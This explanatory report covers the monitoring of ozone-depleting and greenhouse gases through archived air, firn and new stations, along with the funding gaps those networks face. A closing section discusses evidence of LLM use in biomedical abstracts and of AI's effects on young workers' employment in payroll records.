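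NASA could correct its record because it had kept the original measurements. The team created new profiles by extending the pattern of the 200 and 250 DU profiles to lower ozone amounts, then recalculated the ozone totals. If the software had stored only the values that passed its checks, the satellite's evidence for October 1983 would have been lost. But keeping the raw data does not ensure that anyone will look at them. Farman complained that agencies would spend millions of dollars launching an instrument but would not pay one person to examine the data it sent back.

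## Gases that were on nobody's list

NASA's team used stored measurements to correct its ozone record, but detecting a gas that the instrument never recorded requires samples of air from the time. Scientists have used tanks of old air from Cape Grim in Tasmania and air trapped in polar snow to trace several synthetic gases back through decades when nobody knew they were in the atmosphere.

### Where old air comes from

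The Cape Grim station opened in 1976, and researchers filled the first cylinder of its air archive on 26 April 1978. According to CSIRO's *Cape Grim Air Archive*, they wanted future scientists to be able to measure gases that nobody had yet measured or even discovered, and to remeasure known gases with better instruments. They have typically added four to six cylinders a year since, and now have about 170. The earliest cylinders had carried oxygen for American warplane crews in the Second World War. Newer ones have polished steel interiors, which react less with the air.

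Each sample contains 1,000 litres of air, according to *Cape Grim Air Archive* (2025), an entry in the Australian government's data catalogue. An analysis uses roughly two to six litres, so one cylinder holds enough air for a few hundred.

To trace a newly noticed gas, scientists prepare a reference standard, measure the gas in the old cylinders, plot the results against the filling dates, and infer yearly emissions from the curve.

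For years before 1978, researchers use firn, which is old snow that has become compact but has not yet turned to ice. Air fills the gaps between the grains, and deeper air is older, up to about a century. Researchers drill into the firn and pump air out at different depths. Because gases diffuse through the gaps, each depth holds a blend of air from many years, whereas a cylinder holds air from one date. Researchers use a model to undo the blending, and they tune it with gases whose history they already know, such as carbon dioxide and CFC-11. Several histories can still fit the same few measurements, so firn shows the decade in which a gas appeared more reliably than a brief rise or fall in its emissions.

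### SF5CF3, an unexplained pair of peaks

William Sturges of the University of East Anglia and his colleagues were measuring CFCs and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment, in air from the stratosphere when they noticed peaks they could not identify, made up of the fragments SF5 and CF3. In *A potent greenhouse gas identified in the atmosphere* (2000), they attributed the peaks to SF5CF3, which nobody had reported in the atmosphere before. Some of the air came from above 32 km, and the gas had to be long-lived to reach that height.

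Air from Antarctic firn showed that SF5CF3 had risen from almost nothing in the late 1960s to about 0.12 ppt in 1999, when it was growing by 0.008 ppt a year. Each ppt in the atmosphere weighs about 35,000 tonnes, and so little of the gas breaks down that emissions roughly equal the growth, or about 280 tonnes a year.

The team guessed the source wrongly. Because SF5CF3 levels had risen almost exactly in step with those of SF6, they suggested that it formed when electric arcs passed through SF6 in high-voltage equipment. Immediately after publication, the American manufacturer 3M wrote to the journal that one source was its own production of certain fluorochemicals. The process made PFOS, a chemical used in foams and stain-resistant coatings, and 3M said it would soon cut back production in the United States.

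Sturges, Oram and colleagues (2012), in *Emissions halted of the potent greenhouse gas SF5CF3*, used Cape Grim air to test the two explanations. SF6 kept rising after 2002 while SF5CF3 levelled off, which ruled out a fixed link between them. SF5CF3 emissions had peaked at around 300 tonnes a year in 1996–1997 and fallen rapidly between 2000 and 2003, when 3M stopped making PFOS. The study's model put SF5CF3 levels in the Arctic 21% above those in the Antarctic in 1996, but samples from passenger flights between Germany and South Africa in 2009–2011 showed no difference between north and south, as expected if emissions had practically ceased.

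The discovery probably had little to do with the fall in emissions, since they had peaked before the paper appeared and 3M was already planning to cut production. Total emissions were only about 5,000 tonnes. Molecule for molecule, SF5CF3 was the strongest greenhouse gas then known in the atmosphere, but at 0.15 ppt its warming effect is less than a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre. Sturges told Science News (*Newfound gas is greenhouse powerhouse*) that it was "not a present-day threat" but needed watching. The gas has a lifetime of about 900 years, so nearly all of it is still in the air.

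### Four gases that damage ozone

The next gases found were closer relatives of those the networks already measured. In *Newly detected ozone depleting substances in the atmosphere* (2014), Laube, Newland and colleagues reported three CFCs and an HCFC that nobody had detected in the atmosphere before. They measured the four gases in air collected at Cape Grim, Tasmania, from 1978 to 2012 and in firn air collected in Greenland in 2008. All four first appeared in the 1960s. Their levels rose in Greenland before Tasmania, which suggests that most of the sources were in the northern hemisphere.

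| Gas | Level in late 2012 (ppt) | Total emissions to mid-2012 (Gg, at least) | Ozone damage per tonne (CFC-11 = 1) | Recent emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-112 | 0.44 | 19.6 | 0.88 | Close to zero by 2012 |
| CFC-112a | 0.07 | 3.6 | 0.88 | Close to zero by 2012 |
| CFC-113a | 0.48 | 20.5 | 0.68 | More than doubled from 2010 to 2012 |
| HCFC-133a | 0.37 | 30.5 | 0.02 | About tripled after 2009 |

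Weighted by the damage each tonne does, these emissions equal about 35 Gg of CFC-11, built up over several decades. CFC-11 emissions in 2012–2019 exceeded their earlier average by twice that amount, 70 Gg. HCFC-133a accounts for the most tonnes but under 2% of the damage.

The Montreal Protocol already covered all four gases, but they were not on the scientists' lists. The protocol's reporting rules also made them hard to notice, because countries need not report isomers (compounds with the same atoms in a different arrangement) separately. A country can therefore report CFC-113a as its isomer CFC-113, even though CFC-113 had been declining for more than a decade while CFC-113a kept rising. The two gases' peaks also merge in the instrument on the fragment that Laube's team used to measure CFC-113a, and CFC-113 is roughly 150 times as abundant.

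CFC-113a and HCFC-133a are intermediates in some processes for making common refrigerants, and a 2003 list of treaty exemptions included CFC-113a as an ingredient for insecticides. Manufacturers may have used the other two as raw materials or as solvents for cleaning electronics. Laube and colleagues could not tell whether the gases had leaked from permitted uses or came from production that the treaty forbids. The *Supplementary information* to their paper lists only one report of HCFC-133a production, 1,490 tonnes in one country in 2010, but they estimated global emissions that year at about 3,100 tonnes. The difference does not prove a breach, because factories do not have to report intermediates.

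### Five CFCs that increased after the ban

Once scientists have identified a gas, they can track its trend, as they did with CFC-11. In *Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020*, Western, Vollmer and colleagues (2023) tracked CFC-112a, CFC-113a and three others, CFC-13, CFC-114a and CFC-115. Their measurements came from 14 sites, according to the chemistry magazine ChemistryViews. All five became more abundant during a decade when the treaty banned CFC production for uses that would release them.

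Western and Laube explain in *Countries agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1980s* that CFC-13 and CFC-113a continued earlier increases, with CFC-113a accelerating around 2016. CFC-114a and CFC-115 had been stable since the 2000s and CFC-112a had been falling, but all three began to rise around 2013–2014. Prinn and colleagues note that AGAGE's published list of gases for 2016 still combined CFC-114 and CFC-114a into a single figure. Combining them can hide a rise in the scarcer gas.

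Between 2010 and 2020, annual emissions of the five gases rose from the equivalent of 1.6 ± 0.2 Gg of CFC-11 to 4.2 ± 0.4 Gg. That increase is about a fifth of the extra 13 Gg a year of CFC-11 itself. Western and Laube put the resulting loss at around 0.002% of the world's stratospheric ozone. The effect on the climate is less trivial. Emissions in 2020 caused as much warming as 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as Switzerland emits.

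CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115 probably escape from factories that make HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs. The treaty allows these factories to use CFCs as raw materials, and some CFCs also form when a reaction stops partway. HFC production in developing countries grew around the time these emissions rose, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Martin Vollmer of Empa, a co-author of the paper, said in Sciena's *Emissions of banned ozone-destroying chemicals increasing* that he and his colleagues knew of no current process that would account for the emissions of CFC-13 and CFC-112a.

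Researchers are noticing these gases now partly because the larger CFC sources have shrunk. Western told Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, that emissions from banned uses had fallen so low that previously minor sources were now visible.

### Looking for everything at once

Sturges noticed SF5CF3 because he happened to be recording two of its fragments for other gases. Non-target screening makes such finds less dependent on luck. *Automated fragment formula annotation for electron ionisation, high resolution mass spectrometry* (Guillevic, Guillevic and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works on an instrument at Empa.

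The instrument collects trace gases from up to six litres of air. As in a Medusa, a cold trap captures the gases and a column separates them before the instrument breaks up their molecules. A time-of-flight detector then measures the mass of each charged fragment by timing it over a set distance. It records every fragment between 24 and 300 mass units six times a second. Fragments that appear at the same moment probably came from the same compound.

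Software called ALPINAC then looks for chemical formulas that fit each mass. It draws on nine elements and lists every combination that satisfies

|Σ aᵢmᵢ − m| ≤ u

Here m is the measured mass, mᵢ is the mass of an atom of element i, aᵢ is the number of such atoms, and u is the uncertainty, on average about 0.006 mass units. A fragment of mass 116.907 fits one carbon and three chlorine atoms (CCl3). It also fits three hydrogens, a chlorine and a bromine, at 116.911. To remove impossible formulas, the software calculates

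D = 1 + ½ Σ aᵢ(Vᵢ − 2)

where Vᵢ is the number of bonds an atom of element i can form, and rejects any formula with a negative D. CCl3 gives 0.5 and passes. The rival gives −1.5, because hydrogen, chlorine and bromine each form only one bond and five such atoms cannot hold together.

The software next checks whether the candidate formulas could be pieces of a common molecule, and discards most of those that fit with none of the others. It also compares isotope peaks. About a quarter of chlorine atoms are two mass units heavier than the rest, so CCl3 should produce a second peak two units higher and about 96% as tall. The software then ranks the formulas, adjusts their contributions to match the measured peaks, and repeats this until they account for about 95% of the signal.

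*Automated fragment formula annotation for electron ionisation, high resolution mass spectrometry* describes software tested on 36 compounds that AGAGE already measures. According to a figure in the paper, it produced 353 fragment formulas, of which 343 were correct. Guillevic and colleagues also tested it on 23 other compounds, including newer refrigerants. These tests show that the software can interpret clean signals from known gases, which is easier than finding an unknown gas among faint and overlapping peaks.

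Identifying fragments is also easier than identifying the molecule. About 40% of such spectra contain no signal from the whole molecule, so its mass can't be measured directly. With SF5CF3, for example, the software recognised the SF5 and CF3 fragments but could not put them together, and proposed SF5 and CF4 instead. An analyst can search a library of more than 250,000 known spectra, but a new pollutant may not be in it.

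CFC-113 and CFC-113a have the same formula, so chemists can't tell them apart by formula alone. They need to run a pure sample of the suspected compound through the same instrument. If the sample leaves the column at the same time as the unknown gas and breaks into the same fragments in the same proportions, they have identified the gas, and they can use known dilutions of the sample to measure it. Laube's team bought its reference compounds from chemical suppliers, but someone would have to make the sample if the gas were a by-product that nobody sells.

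Even this search misses gases that never reach the detector. The software's isotope check is less useful for fluorine and iodine, because each has only one stable isotope. The software also leaves out silicon, phosphorus and metals because they are rare in atmospheric gases, so it could not give the right formula for a compound that contained one.

### From detection to harm

A newly detected gas has no established lifetime or measured effect on ozone, and without those nobody can say how much harm it does. Laube's team estimated lifetimes by comparing each new CFC with CFC-11 in stratospheric air. Both become scarcer as ultraviolet light destroys them, and the gas with the shorter lifetime disappears faster relative to its starting level. Leaving out corrections for changing emissions,

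τ(new) ≈ τ(CFC-11) × (C(new) / C(CFC-11)) / s

C is a gas's average level in the lower atmosphere, and s is the slope, or how many ppt of the new gas disappear for each ppt of CFC-11 that does. The team had levels of 0.423 ppt for CFC-112 and 227.9 ppt for CFC-11, a slope of 0.0017 and an assumed CFC-11 lifetime of 45 years. That gives CFC-112 a lifetime of 49 years, close to their corrected result of 51. But the slope was uncertain by about a third, so the lifetime could be anywhere from 37 to 82 years. It also scales with the CFC-11 lifetime, and would be about a fifth longer with the 55 years that AGAGE now uses.

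Scientists are still revising such estimates for gases they have known about much longer. In April 2026, Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues published new lifetime estimates for four minor CFCs. Those for CFC-13 and CFC-115 fell outside the previous range of uncertainty, which suggests that past emissions of both were larger than previously calculated.

### Why keep samples without a known use

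In 1978 nobody could have cited CFC-113a as a reason to start the Cape Grim air archive, but the archive later gave Laube's team a 34-year record of the gas. Without it, they would have known that the level was 0.48 ppt but had little idea whether it was rising. In the 2000s CFC-113a increased by only about 0.013 ppt a year, barely more than the measurement uncertainty of 0.010 ppt, so a laboratory without old air samples would have needed several years to establish a trend.

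Stored data can serve part of the same purpose more cheaply. Empa saves the complete raw output of each screening run, so analysts can search old files for a gas they identify later. But the files do not record gases that the trap failed to catch, and analysts cannot remeasure the same air with a better instrument. Stored air has other gaps. For example, CFC-112a was unstable in the canisters used before 1999, so Laube's team had to reconstruct its earlier history from firn. Like other clean-air records, the archive also cannot show which country emitted a gas.

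The archive's founders had to choose a clean site, suitable containers and regular dates, but they did not need to know which gases would matter. *Old diving tank air extends CSIRO Air Archive* (2010) describes an unplanned sample, a diving tank that a Melbourne shop filled in 1968, ten years before the archive began. Its city air gave CSIRO new data on some refrigerants and aluminium-smelter gases, but only because hardly anyone in Melbourne used them then. CSIRO's Paul Fraser said a tank filled on a clean stretch of coast would have been much more useful for carbon dioxide or the common CFCs.

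## Blind regions and unstable funding

Old air can show when a gas first appeared, but tracing where it came from requires a station downwind of the factories, and much of the world has none. Doniger, Fralick and Kaur of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US campaign group, quote a 2020 list of the gaps by the Ozone Research Managers, a forum of atmospheric scientists. Coverage was largely absent in eastern Europe, western, southern and central Asia, all of South America and most of Africa. It was also missing in parts of North America and large parts of South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand. Well-covered regions include north-western Europe and the parts of eastern Asia around Gosan and Hateruma.

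These gaps exist partly because the networks' founders wanted clean air and chose sites far from factories.

### How close a station has to be

Mylona (2025), in *Atmospheric Monitoring of Substances Controlled under the Montreal Protocol*, a presentation for the Ozone Secretariat, gives a rule of thumb. A well-placed station should ideally lie less than about 1,000–2,000 km from the region it is meant to observe. A rough calculation shows why. Downwind of a source, the mole fraction of the gas rises by

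c = q / (w × h × u × n)

Here q is the emission in moles per second, w and h are the width and depth of the plume, u is the wind speed, and n is the number of moles of air in a cubic metre, about 40 near the ground. A source of 1 Gg of CFC-11 a year emits 0.23 moles a second. Suppose that after 500 km its plume is 150 km wide and 1 km deep, in a wind of 5 metres a second. CFC-11 in the plume is about 8 ppt above the baseline, which an instrument precise to half a ppt can easily detect. After crossing an ocean, the plume might be 1,500 km wide and 5 km deep, in a wind of 10 metres a second. The excess would then be about 0.1 ppt, too small to detect in a single sample.

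Emissions from blind regions still raise the global average. One gigagram of CFC-11 adds about 0.04 ppt whether it came from Brazil or India. Once the air has mixed, the molecules are indistinguishable, so the global average can reveal excess emissions but not their location. This is why scientists found the source region for only about half of the unexpected CFC-11, and why more than half of the HFC-23 emitted in 2023 has no known location.

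A station within range of a source also needs wind from that direction to detect its emissions. The Secretariat's advisers simulated a site at 18°N on the coast of Viet Nam and found that it would sample different regions in different seasons. The site is about 900 km from Guangzhou, so when the winter monsoon blows from the north-east, a station at the site might detect emissions from southern China that Gosan misses.

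### Ten places for new stations

In a 2021 commentary in *Nature*, Ray Weiss, a senior AGAGE scientist, and colleagues drew attention to the gaps. The treaty's scientific panel wrote a white paper on the same problem. *Expanding the Watch*, a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) article (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026), reports that the panel concluded that existing regional monitoring could not identify the sources of anomalous emissions. In 2021 the treaty's members asked for options and costs, and in 2023 they asked for a map of possible sites. In 2024, in *Decision XXXVI/1* (Ozone Secretariat), they set aside $400,000 to evaluate sites. The decision also stresses the importance of consulting a country before taking even exploratory samples there, so a government that does not want a station can probably prevent one.

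An advisory committee compared maps of likely emissions with wind patterns and chose ten locations. It gave priority to five: southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and central and southern South America. The other five, North Africa, Mexico, northern South America, Russia and West Africa, will have to wait. The committee's maps show circles with radii of 500 and 1,000 km around each site as the approximate area it could sample. The ten sites would fill the largest gaps, but even if none of the larger circles overlapped or extended over the sea, they would cover only about 31 million square kilometres, or a fifth of the world's land.

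Scientists have tested one site in southern Asia, on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, with EU money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, a progress report for the members' 2025 meeting, lists the problems they had. Customs delayed the flasks. Hydrocarbons from nearby sources interfered with the measurement of some gases, though a tower taller than 30 metres might have reduced the interference. Faults took a long time to diagnose because the laboratory was far from the island. The team concluded that it takes two years of measurements to have confidence in the emissions estimates.

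The project also produced a useful result about cost. Alistair Manning and Luke Western took frequent measurements from eastern Asia and discarded most of them, to imitate a station that samples daily, every other day or weekly. Daily and every-other-day samples gave emissions and trends close to those from the full data, though more frequent sampling located the sources better. A country could therefore start with flasks and buy an automated instrument later. The Secretariat's estimates for five years of measurements are:

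| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One station with an automated instrument | $1.1 million | $2.4 million |
| One station with daily flasks | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Five stations (two automated) | $5.2 million | $12.5 million |
| Ten stations (four automated) | $10.4 million | $25.1 million |

The totals for five and ten stations include management and a reserve for unexpected costs. Using an existing tower, building and power supply would cut the low estimate by 22% for an automated station and by 58% for one that fills flasks automatically each day.

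### The 2026 meeting ends without a decision

By July 2026 the plan had made some progress. The Ozone Secretariat's 2026 report of the same title records that Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in continuing talks about stations. The committee had also consulted India and Saudi Arabia, but neither had yet expressed interest. India's absence matters most for HFC-23, because no station can yet be used to check its report of zero emissions. In June the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for complying with the treaty, had agreed to support pilot projects.

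The treaty's members held their 38th meeting in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and adopted no decision on monitoring. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they acknowledged that the gaps were important but could not agree on matters such as operational arrangements for host countries. They had also discussed who would govern and pay for the stations, who would share the data, and who would be liable. These details matter to a host because a station on its territory could produce evidence against it or its neighbours.

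Pilot projects can presumably still go ahead, because the Fund had already agreed to support them, but they will compete for less money than expected. The meeting gave the Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had put the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Donors had questioned such figures in July, when Australia and the United States argued that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

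Even the high estimate for ten stations is about $5 million a year, or 2% of the Fund's new annual budget. But that is close to the whole 2026 budget of the trust fund that pays for the treaty's own operations, which was $5.9 million (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The Secretariat expects that trust fund's cash to fall below its required reserve by 2031. New stations are therefore affordable only if a larger fund or a national government pays for them. If the two-year pilot that Bhola's team recommended started in 2027, it would end in 2029, eleven years after Montzka's paper.

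### NOAA's funding dispute

Funding for the existing network is also insecure. NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, which detected the rise in CFC-11, belongs to the agency's Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research. Freedman reported in the CNN article *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* that the Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed abolishing that office because of its work on climate change. Congress refused, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill with $634 million for the office, which the Senate was about to pass too.

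Appropriated money reaches a laboratory only after the executive branch releases it. More than half of the laboratory's scientists work for CIRES, an institute at the University of Colorado that depends on NOAA grants. KUNC's *Half of staff at Boulder's NOAA Global Monitoring Lab face furloughs* (2026) reports that the government paused those grants on 27 February and that the money for the laboratory's CIRES staff ran out on 24 March. The university told 42 employees that they would go on unpaid leave from 15 May unless the funds arrived. It had covered late payments before because it trusted the government to pay, but Waleed Abdalati, who directs CIRES, said the university could no longer take that risk.

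In April Senator Chris Van Hollen accused the White House budget office of illegally blocking money that Congress had approved, according to Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026). By then the administration had again proposed abolishing NOAA's research office, as part of a cut to the agency's budget from $6.1 billion to $4.5 billion.

It is unclear whether the 42 employees went on leave in May. There is weak evidence that the laboratory's work continued. In July the Ozone Secretariat described NOAA as supplying its standards to others and comparing them with AGAGE's. CIRES's *Research*, an undated web page, describes the institute's agreement with NOAA as current. Neither source shows how many people remain or whether any site missed samples.

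AGAGE could still track the global average if NOAA's network shrank, but scientists would lose the independent check that made the CFC-11 finding convincing. AGAGE also depends partly on NASA, so although the two networks measure independently, both rely on US federal funding. The same budget request sought to cut NASA's science spending by nearly half, which Congress also rejected. Doniger and colleagues, who oppose the cuts, call it precarious for the treaty to rely so heavily on one country.

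### Why nobody can repair a gap later

If a station misses a week of sampling, it can't collect that week's air later. Air stored in cylinders at Cape Grim and trapped in polar firn could help scientists reconstruct the global level of a stable gas, but not the short plumes that reveal a region's emissions.

A gap also makes the measurements on either side harder to compare, because the old and new equipment never run side by side. Suppose a laboratory closes for two years, loses its reference tanks, and restarts with standards that differ from the old ones by half a percent. For CFC-11 at 230 ppt, this would create a false step of 1.15 ppt, or 0.58 ppt for each missing year. In the mass balance, that would look like a change in emissions of about 14 Gg a year, slightly more than the real rise that Montzka's team found. If the tanks survive, the laboratory can avoid this error, but it can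 still calculate only the average emissions across the gap, not when they changed.

Staff are also hard to replace. AFP's *In Colorado, Trump cuts to climate research take toll* describes a NOAA forecasting division in Boulder where about ten people, including the head, left together in 2025. Abdalati told Newsmax that a programme like his is "much easier to break than it is to reconstitute".

The Ocean Observatories Initiative, a US network of more than 900 sensors, cost $386 million to build. In 2026 the National Science Foundation began removing most of the sensors, then reversed its decision in June after protests from scientists and Congress. Crews were unloading the last of six buoys from the Pacific Northwest when they heard about the reversal, according to KLCC's *Trump administration halts dismantling of ocean-monitoring system* (2026). Putting the buoys back could take several months,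 and the data for that period will be permanently missing.

### Defending a record of no change

Crab fishermen check the ocean network's buoys for waves and weather before going to sea, so they noticed at once when some went offline. A halocarbon network lacks such supporters because people don't use CFC-11 measurements in their daily work. In most years, the measurements show that the gas fell about as much as expected. They are the main evidence that the treaty works, but a budget official can't easily use expected results to justify funding. If monitoring also deters some factories from cheating, it will find fewer violations to report.

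The harm from a funding cut also comes late. With both networks working, scientists needed about five years to detect and publish the rise in CFC-11. An official who closed a station would probably have left the job before anyone could know what the station would have detected. The official's country would also keep all the savings while sharing the loss with every other country.

There is a reasonable case for spending less on monitoring. Long records have no natural end point, and an agency that maintains all of them has less money for new work. The National Science Foundation defended its plan as a response to "evolving scientific priorities and emerging technologies", according to the Associated Press article *National Science Foundation reverses decision to dismantle oceans-monitoring network after outcry* (2026). Scientists quoted in the article said that no scientific review had preceded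 the decision, but that objection concerns how the agency decided and doesn't rule out cuts. Manning and Western's test also suggests that some stations could sample less often with little loss.

Ten new stations costing a total of $5 million a year would pay for themselves by preventing 0.4 Gg of HFC-23 emissions annually, less than 3% of the current total, even if avoiding the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide were worth just $1. But more detection may achieve nothing without enforcement. AGAGE's data exposed the HFC-23 gap years ago, and it is still open. The money might do more good if it paid for measurements beside known factories, although regional stations are better for detecting emissions from factories nobody knows about.

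Satellites cover nearly the whole globe, but Dulguerov and colleagues explain that for ozone they complement ground instruments, which provide the stable long-term reference that keeps satellite data accurate. Industrial gases are harder to observe from above. In the earlier example, the plume 500 km from a 1 Gg source raised CFC-11 by 8 ppt, but only in the lowest kilometre of air. Averaged over the full height of the atmosphere, the increase is less than 1 ppt, or about 0.4%. The ozone network aims for an accuracy of 1–3%, so a satellite that measured CFC-11 with that accuracy would miss the plume. The administration's budget request would have closed NOAA's laboratories and cancelled several Earth-observing missions, so it did not offer satellites as a replacement.

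Spreading the work among more countries would be a better safeguard. Europe has funded a new calibration centre, China is preparing another, and laboratories in both are becoming able to analyse flasks from new sites. But this is not a complete solution. Japan recently closed a centre that calibrated instruments and checked data for WMO's ozone network in Asia and the south-west Pacific.

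## AI effects found in records kept for other purposes

Halocarbon networks struggle to keep their funding because few people need their readings from day to day. Some records that can reveal the effects of AI don't have this problem. Medical researchers need an index of published papers and employers need to pay their staff, so the index and payroll records keep growing whether or not anyone is studying AI. Both also started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely available large language model (LLM), a type of AI system that writes and edits text. The earlier years provide a baseline for estimating what the records would show if LLMs had never arrived.

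Researchers have used records kept for other purposes to study AI's effects on scientific writing and on the hiring of young people. There is no longer serious doubt that scientific writing has changed, but economists still disagree about what happened to hiring.

### Words that became too common

PubMed is a US government index of biomedical papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They focused on 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024.

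The method comes from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak's team extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024. They left out 2023 because LLMs might already have affected it. If a word appeared in 3.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 3.2% in 2022, for example, the line gives 3.6% for 2024. If the word actually appeared in 6%, there are two ways to express the excess:

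δ = p − q = 6% − 3.6% = 2.4 percentage points

r = p / q = 6 / 3.6 ≈ 1.7

If p is a word's actual frequency and q its expected frequency, the gap δ = p − q is better for finding excess use of common words, and the ratio r = p/q is better for rare ones. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was modest, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

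Some words become more common every year, so the team repeated the calculation for each year from 2013. "Ebola" reached ten times its expected frequency in 2015 and "Zika" forty times in 2017, yet before the pandemic no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. The team counted 190 words with an unusual excess in 2021, the pandemic's peak, and 454 in 2024.

Nearly all the excess words during the pandemic referred to a subject, such as "remdesivir", but 379 of those in 2024 were style words, mostly verbs, that could appear in a paper on anything. A shared writing tool would make authors throughout medicine write "notably" and "crucial" more often, while a new disease or research field would not.

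Earlier researchers had mostly started with words they knew LLMs favoured, or with LLM text they had generated for comparison. Kobak's team instead searched the whole vocabulary for words that had become more common. But they suspected LLMs from the start, and their method would miss any effect that left word frequencies unchanged.

### From a minimum to an estimate

Each excess word gives a minimum estimate of LLM use. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, LLMs probably helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining words raises the minimum, because an LLM-assisted abstract without "potential" may contain "delves", so the team counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4. The team concluded that LLMs had processed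 at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, which would be about 200,000 papers a year.

The minimum share of papers written with LLMs' help was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computing papers from China. These differences may partly reflect how well authors hide their use of LLMs. Native English speakers might use them just as often but be quicker to delete words that sound unnatural.

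An August 2026 update, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak), indicates that the original minimum was far too low. The paper analysed 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025, this time including the full text. It used the same 379 style words but based the expected frequencies on the five years 2018–2022.

Let β be the share of texts that an LLM helped to write. Let h be the share of purely human texts that contain a given word, and m the share of LLM-assisted texts that do. The share of all texts containing the word is then

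P = (1 − β)h + βm, which gives β = (P − h) / (m − h)

The share of abstracts edited by an LLM (β) must be at least (P − h) / (1 − h), where P is the share of all abstracts that contain a given word and h is the share expected without LLMs. This is a minimum because the share of LLM-edited abstracts that contain the word (m) cannot be observed directly but cannot exceed 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%, so β was at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. The 17-point gap alone understates LLM use because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and an LLM could edit those without adding to the excess.

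If the group of words is large enough, nearly every LLM-assisted text contains at least one of them. Then m is close to 1, and the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate. In simulations, this method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. For real papers, it gave these results:

| | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

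The figures for full papers are higher because they count LLM use anywhere in the main text. For passages of equal length, the December 2025 estimates were 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

The new method is more sensitive to errors in the baseline. If researchers expect 90% of human texts to contain a word from the group and find that 95% of all texts do, the formula gives 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. If human habits had changed and the correct baseline was 92%, the answer would be 0.03 / 0.08, or 38%. Such a change is plausible because people who read a lot of LLM text may copy its vocabulary, while others may avoid it. The problem also gets worse as more time passes since the last year of writing unaffected by LLMs.

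Holzwarth and colleagues expect these effects to be small, and surveys support their estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs to help them write. Surveys have their own sources of error, such as people's reluctance to admit using an LLM, but they don't depend on word frequencies.

Even a perfect estimate of LLM use would not measure harm. An LLM can add "crucial" to an abstract whether it corrects a Korean author's grammar or invents a reference. Finding the harm would require other evidence, such as checks on whether cited papers exist.

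### Young workers in payroll records

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The economists assigned workers to occupations by job title, then sorted the occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by LLMs. They call the most susceptible occupations "AI-exposed".

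Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, so these occupations are not simply shrinking. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left.

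Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because other occupations took on more of them. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Across all ages, employment grew 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% for the whole sample, and the economists did not find widespread job losses from AI. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

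One reason for caution is that occupations exposed to AI employ many more graduates than others. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates halves that gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. The adjusted figure is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, harmed graduates' prospects. But if LLMs replace the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

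Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed group, young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen 30. The first 13 points or so of that fall, which had happened by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 came later, so the end of the boom does not explain them.

The payroll sample also over-represents large firms. For 2022–2024, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a 2-point difference between the most and least exposed groups, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but differ sharply for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain some of the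 discrepancy. Young people may also have found similar jobs at firms outside the payroll sample.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

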